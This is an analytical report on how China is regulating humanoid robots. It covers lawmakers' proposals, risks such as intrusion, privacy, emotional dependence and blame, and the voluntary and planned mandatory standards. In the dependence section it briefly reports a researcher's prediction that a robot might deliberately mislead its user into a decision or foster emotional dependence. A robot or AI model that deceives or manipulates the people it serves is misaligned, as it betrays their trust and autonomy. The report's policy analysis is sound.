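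Remote access adds a physical danger. A manufacturer may connect to a robot to update its software, or to let an employee steer it through a task it can't manage alone. An intruder who gains access to this connection could spy on the household and move the robot's arms. A robot could therefore pass a safety test that ignores cybersecurity even though an intruder could use it to harm its owner.

Testers can check much of this by trying to break into the robot's systems and by seeing whether recordings leave the building, how long the company keeps them and whether the resident can delete them. In April 2026, ISO had a working draft with security and privacy requirements for humanoid robot datasets. The draft concerns how organisations manage data for building AI models, so it would not settle what a robot may record in someone's bedroom.

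Of the three members Global Times interviewed, only Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher, mentioned ethical and privacy safeguards, and he did not say what they should be. He mentioned them while asking for better recognition of older people's speech and emotions, more investment in hardware, and the inclusion of care robots in an MIIT equipment catalogue that would qualify the robots for incentives.

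### Dependence, deception and blame

A human-like body can lead people to expect too much of a robot. In a survey of 50 people, the IEEE group found that users judge what a robot can do largely by how human it looks. For example, someone might assume that a robot with a face would notice a stroke, even if it has no way to detect one.

People may also grow attached to humanoid robots. Yang Qingfeng, who studies the ethics of technology, told Xinmin Weekly in March 2025 that users could become emotionally dependent on them, and that this could harm their relationships with other people. Yang said a robot might also take over somebody's role in a family, or deliberately mislead its user into a decision. These were predictions, and Yang gave no case involving a humanoid. In the IEEE group's 12 interviews with potential users, people wanted eye contact, an empathetic tone and a robot that could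 read slight facial expressions. Those features would probably encourage attachment, so a rule against dependence would restrict something customers want.

Some deception is easier to regulate. A lifelike robot might fool someone with poor sight or dementia into thinking it is a person. A rule could require the robot to identify itself as a machine, and a tester could check by asking it. Regulators would find it harder to protect a user who knows the robot is a machine but believes it loves them. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow users for months and see, for instance, whether they stopped visiting friends.

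Every kind of harm raises the question of who is to blame. If a care robot drops a resident, the cause might be a weak joint, a software update, poor maintenance or a remote operator's mistake, and a different company could be responsible for each. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that poor data governance may leave legal accountability unclear after an accident. A rule could require the robot to record its actions and commands, and require one named company to carry insurance.

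### Early attempts at rules

Five organisations, including Shanghai's law society and AI industry association, published guidelines on some of these risks in July 2024, before most of the members' remarks, according to *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development* (Oitzman, 2024). Humanoids were to "safeguard human dignity" and not threaten people's security. The guidelines also called for privacy protection, training in ethical use, safety assessments and emergency response systems. Xinmin Weekly described them as open for signature, which implies that signing was voluntary. No official safety standard for humanoids existed at the time, according to Oitzman, so a company that signed had no agreed test to show that its robot was safe.

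More concrete demands came after a humanoid walking in a Macau street frightened residents in early March 2026. Zhou Jiajun and Gao Ansheng, two Macau legislators, raised the incident in a joint speech on 19 March. They mentioned no injury but asked for limits on where and how fast robots may move, an emergency stop, controls on cameras and sound recording, and a ban on frightening the public. Owners would have to register robots used in public areas and buy liability insurance. Commercial events would need permission or advance notice, as drone flights do.

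This speech was given in a legislature, outside the CPPCC, but it turned all three of Xu's worries into duties that an official could check. The physical rules would still need work, because an emergency stop could make a two-legged robot fall on the person who pressed it. The legislators also wanted registration to include a safety certificate, but international standards offered little basis for certifying humanoids in public places.

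The industry's own response to lifelike robots was vaguer. On 30 June 2026 UBTech launched the U1, a series of full-size companion robots priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about $17,000 to $140,000). The company said the robots' AI model could recognise more than 20 emotions and was designed for long-term companionship, and it reported more than 13,000 orders. Days later the Robot Branch of the China Machinery Industry Federation noted the excitement over such launches and urged companies to observe ethical limits and protect privacy, according to Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal* (2026).

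UBTech endorsed the appeal the same night. This was easy to do because the appeal, as Gasgoo reported it, contained no test, deadline or penalty and did not mention emotional dependence. UBTech said that the U1 processes data locally where possible and lets users manage their own data, claims that an outside laboratory could verify. In August 2026, a draft MIIT guideline called for standards on ethical requirements and social-impact assessments, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

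### Is it too early for detailed rules?

Designs are still changing quickly, and a detailed rule could lock in today's technology. A standard that prescribed a particular sensor or way of walking might exclude a safer design that appeared a year later. Novanta describes avoiding overly prescriptive requirements as one of the central challenges for ISO's drafters. On ethics, Yang similarly wanted firm basic values for humanoids but did not want rules to restrict their ability to evolve.

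People are already sharing space with humanoid robots. Aaron Prather, who chaired the IEEE group, said in ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024) that standards bodies used to wait until a robot was on the market, but humanoids were developing too fast for that. By October 2026, several companies had large advance orders for humanoids meant to work beside people, and the machines were expected to leave their safety cages within 18 months, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026). Homes will be harder to make safe than factories, because children, pets, clutter and changing light create situations that developers have not foreseen. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told Koetsier that humanoids were about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from such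 failures, though his company has an interest in saying so.

The worry about changing designs is a good reason not to prescribe how a robot is built, but a weak one for having no limits. A maximum contact force can apply to a robot on legs or wheels, whatever software it runs. Rules can also be too general. Prather and Keller complain that current standards require makers to avoid instability without defining how much is acceptable. Limits are harder to set when nobody has the data, as with the force a frail person can safely bear during a lift. Regulators could confine those uses to supervised trials until researchers have collected the data.

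## What has the government done since, and did the proposals cause it?

By early December 2026 the government had published six voluntary national standards for humanoid robots and invited comment on plans to write nine mandatory ones. None of them was in force. There is little sign that CPPCC proposals led to them. MIIT had planned much of the work before CPPCC members spoke in March 2025, and robot companies influenced the standards more directly by helping to write them.

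### The first drafts

MIIT drew up its plan for a humanoid standards committee in 2024. Under the plan, the committee would be in charge of voluntary industry standards and would work out certification methods. So when Xu Lijin complained in March 2025 that standards and certification lagged, MIIT already had a plan for both, although the committee did not yet exist.

Work on national standards began first. In April 2025, officials approved the drafting of a series of standards on perception, decision-making, motion control and carrying out tasks, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). This approval lets drafters start but imposes nothing on manufacturers. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which develops the Tiangong humanoid, led the work on motion control and co-led the work on the other three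 subjects.

By September 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation had 15 national standards for humanoid robots in development. Its spokesperson said that safety, drive technology and the use of data would come next, according to GMT8 Press's *The General Administration of Market Supervision is actively promoting the development* (2025).

### Who sits on the standards committee

MIIT proposed 65 members for the committee in November 2025, according to TechNode, and the committee had 76 when it held its founding meeting on 26 December. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that more than half of the members come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, is the chairman, and the vice-chairs include the founder of Unitree and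 a co-founder of AgiBot, two leading makers of humanoids. One of the committee's six original working groups deals with safety.

MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* shows seats for several organisations whose leaders or researchers had spoken at the Two Sessions. They include He Xiaopeng's XPeng, Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Institute of Automation, where Qiao Hong and Zhao Xiaoguang work. Xu Lijin's and He Han's companies are not on the list.

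No consumer group, care-home operator or insurer is on the list either. A few likely buyers of robots have seats, such as China Southern Power Grid and the retailer JD.com, but no organisation on the list represents the people a care robot would lift or film. Robot makers' engineers know what a machine can do, and a safety standard written without them might be unworkable, but they also have a reason to prefer limits their current models already meet.

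Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, is more worried about the defence researchers on the list, who come from an institute of a state military-electronics group and from universities that do weapons research. Cheung expects them to steer humanoids towards military as well as civilian use, and expects the standards to require Chinese encryption. The list shows that these researchers have access to the process, but not what they have asked for. Press accounts of the standards published so far mention no military requirement.

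### What was still missing in March 2026

On 28 February 2026, days before the Two Sessions, the committee released a "standards system" and a first list of 52 standards to write. The system sorts future standards into six subjects: common foundations, the robot's "brain" and computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. It sets no requirements that a robot could meet or fail. More than 120 organisations took part in the work, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*.

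Ethics ranked higher than in 2024, when safety had its own branch but ethics did not. The committee's leaders gave a commercial reason for putting safety first. They told state television that safety standards would probably increase public trust and so speed up the use of robots, China Daily reported. At the same conference, Peng Zhihui, AgiBot's co-founder and a vice-chair of the committee, said that robots were now agile enough for practical use and that companies would next compete over whose robots worked best.

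A national AI standards subcommittee also had eight active standards projects on embodied AI, including one on trustworthiness, and had cancelled another on grading intelligence. SESEC expects that subcommittee and MIIT's to compete. If the two set different tests for the same ability, manufacturers could face the kind of confusion that Xu and He Han complained about.

At the March 2026 session, the known complaints about missing robot standards came from NPC deputies, not members of the CPPCC's National Committee. One deputy, Zhou Yunjie, who heads the appliance maker Haier, told the China Securities Journal that a lack of standards for hardware interfaces and safety performance was holding back large-scale use. Zhou wanted standards for industrial robots covering design, production, testing and use, along with a national research programme, a national dataset and public money for trials.

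Lei Jun of Xiaomi wanted humanoids in particular factory jobs to run for an average of 10,000 hours between failures and complete more than 99 percent of their tasks by 2027. Lei also wanted better protection of data and privacy where robots work. A third deputy, Zhang Jin, president of the robot maker SIASUN, asked for a base in north-east China to test new designs and prepare them for production. Zhang's published remarks contain no request for a safety rule.

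All three run companies with seats on the MIIT committee, so they were calling for standards that their own staff could help write.

### Identity numbers and a hundred standards

In June 2026 the committee launched a platform to follow each humanoid from development to recycling. Under a draft specification, every robot would have a 29-character number: two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual machine. The Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) says the specification "mandates" the numbers, but SESEC lists it as an industry standard, so it would generally be voluntary.

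An identification number could help an investigator find other robots with the same faulty joint, or learn which software a robot was running when it hurt someone, if the manufacturer kept the records up to date. The number alone does not make a robot safer.

MIIT also asked for comments that month on industry standards covering humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories, after-sales service, and connections between systems. Xinhua reported that wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 percent of the inspection points in a substation, and that the lack of standards was holding back the use of humanoids there. The appliance-factory standard would measure how well the robots do their work.

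Deployment was moving faster than regulation. In June MIIT and the state assets regulator began a programme to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy about 10,000. In July Vice-Minister Ke Jixin told the committee's annual meeting that standards must be put into practice (Ma, 2026, *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*). The committee added a working group on data at the same meeting.

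The August draft guideline set a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. MIIT took comments until 23 September. The target is less ambitious than it sounds because, as Xinhua noted, more than 100 humanoid standards were already in development or early study in China and abroad. The target also counts all key standards equally, whether they are guides to connectors or limits on how hard a robot may hit someone.

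### The six standards published in October

The first six national standards for humanoids came out in October 2026, about 18 months after officials approved the drafting of the series. They will take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. All six are voluntary, according to the trade site RFID World. Dobot, which makes and sells humanoids, helped write two of them.

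The standards set minimum performance figures. A robot must update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, because with slower updates its commands fall behind its movements, E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre told *Beijing Daily* (2026). Using one arm, it must succeed in at least 90 percent of attempts to grip a rigid object and 85 percent for a soft or fragile one. E Lei called such figures a floor rather than a ceiling. The grip rates are well below the 99 percent that Lei Jun wanted for factory tasks, though his figure was for completing a task, not gripping an object.

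The clearest safety figure is a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. *Beijing Daily* calls it a safety "red line", but it is a recommendation in a voluntary standard. The limit makes collisions much gentler but addresses only a small part of the danger, because it does little to protect someone underneath a falling robot. An average 66 kg humanoid moving at that speed carries about 8 joules of energy (½ × 66 × 0.5²), but releases about 450 joules if it falls over.

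E Lei said a basic aim of the standards was to make interfaces and communication protocols compatible, and compared this to a common screw hole that lets a parts maker supply many car brands. He Han had wanted similar compatibility. Injury, privacy and ethics were left mostly to later standards.

### Plans for nine mandatory standards

On 30 November the Ministry of Science and Technology addressed those subjects in ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Under the guidelines, developers should make sure that people can pause, adjust or stop a robot, and that nobody mistakes it for a human, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

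Two days later MIIT announced plans for nine mandatory national standards. One would cover the ethical design of humanoids, and the other eight include standards on electrical and mechanical safety. Xinhua lists these provisions for the ethics standard:

- A robot must keep telling people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user must actively confirm before any intimate physical contact.
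- Makers must limit excessive emotional companionship, include a one-touch switch to turn off emotional modes, and not induce emotional dependence.
- Users must give informed consent to the use of their data, and the robot must automatically protect privacy in intimate settings.
- Companies must encrypt stored biometric data, delete data within set times, and destroy the data on scrapped robots so that nobody can recover it.
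- Each robot must carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

The standard would also deal with algorithms, social fairness and responsibility for harm, and would set out duties for everyone from developers to recyclers.

These provisions do not bind anyone yet. The comment period, from 3 to 9 December, covers plans to write the standards, and drafters would still have to write the full text and get it approved. The voluntary series will take effect about two years after officials approved its drafting. If MIIT starts the mandatory standards in early 2027 and they take as long, they will apply from early 2029. The government could move faster, but mandatory limits need more care because they can keep a robot off the market.

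Some of the provisions will be hard to draft. If "intimate" contact includes a lift under the armpits, the standard would have to specify who can confirm that a person with dementia wants it, since they may be unable to confirm it themselves. Switching off a robot's cameras in the bathroom to protect privacy could leave it unable to see while it helps someone out of the bath. Drafters might let the robot keep using its cameras but forbid it to store or send the images.

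The ban on inducing dependence is even harder to check, because dependence takes months to show. Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers should not make longer use or stronger attachment a goal when they optimise a robot, and should give users a way to end the relationship, Xinhua reported. An inspector could check this more easily, using a company's design documents and training targets. The check would miss some cases, since a robot trained only to please its user might also encourage attachment.

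### How the measures compare with the demands

The table pairs the main complaints from members and deputies with the closest national measures. Xu and He Han described the problems but did not ask for most of these measures.

| What the speaker raised | Closest measure | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Lijin, 2025: lagging standards, uneven quality | Six national standards | Published; voluntary; in force from April 2027 |
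| Xu Lijin, 2025: injury | Mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety | Comment on plans to write them |
| Xu Lijin, 2025: data leaks and ethical problems | Mandatory standard on ethical design | Comment on the plan to write it |
| He Han, 2025: no common interfaces | Industry standard on connections between systems | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Xu Lijin, 2025: pilot sites, including care | Trials of elderly-care robots | Planned for 2025 to 2027 |
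| Lei Jun, 2026: a unique code for each robot | 29-character number and tracking platform | Platform launched; a compulsory code only planned |

Certification is the main gap. MIIT promised certification methods in 2024, but none of the measures in the table would require a humanoid to be certified before sale.

The care trials closely match Xu's request for pilot sites. MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs require each trial to last at least six months. Developers must place at least 200 units of a household robot in at least 200 homes, or at least 20 units of a care-home robot in at least 20 care homes. The trials cover care robots of any shape and aim partly to improve safety. They could supply some of the missing evidence on how robots affect frail people if developers record near-misses as well as successes.

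### Did members' requests make a difference?

The CPPCC proposals probably did not cause the six voluntary standards. The standards follow MIIT's 2024 list of urgent work almost item by item. Perception and decision-making, handling, and simulation all have their own standard, and only component interfaces do not. The 2023 *Guiding Opinions* had already asked for test methods covering safety and reliability. Officials approved the drafting of the series within about seven weeks of the March 2025 session, which left little time to propose, plan and approve it from scratch.

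The proposals are more likely to have influenced the mandatory standards. In 2024 MIIT proposed only preliminary research on safety and ethics, and two years later it wanted binding rules on both. Xu's warning about injury, data leaks and human likeness came in between, but it came 21 months before the December announcement, in an interview that MIIT did not have to answer. More recent events explain the change at least as well. Companies had begun to sell humanoids as companions, and Xinhua's report on the planned ethics standard cites the spread of humanoids into home care, elderly care and childcare as background. According to Cheung, the Party's Central Committee had also made humanoids a focus of its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan. Ministries have far more reason to act on those recommendations than on advice from a CPPCC member.

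An MIIT reply to a national CPPCC proposal would be the best evidence of whether the proposals caused government action. If the National Committee registered a proposal on humanoid safety in 2025, a reply should exist, but none appears to be public. Even a favourable reply might not show causation, because officials can label a proposal "adopted" when the work was already under way, as they did in the Putuo case. A reply would be convincing if MIIT named a project it started after receiving the proposal and explained what the proposal changed.

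Work on the robot identity number was under way before Lei Jun asked for a unique code in March 2026. The committee had launched its own initiative on robot identity on 28 February, before the session began, so the platform's opening in June is weak evidence that his proposal caused it. Lei asked officials to speed up the code, which suggests that he knew about the work, and Xiaomi already had a seat on the committee.

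Members may have had more influence through their jobs than through proposals. Xu Xiaolan, whose Chinese Institute of Electronics runs the standards committee's secretariat, spoke at the committee's founding meeting alongside an MIIT vice-minister, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Industrial and Information Technology Ministry's Committee on Standardization* (2025). Her institute also helped organise the drafting of the identity-number specification, and she did not need a CPPCC proposal for any of this work.
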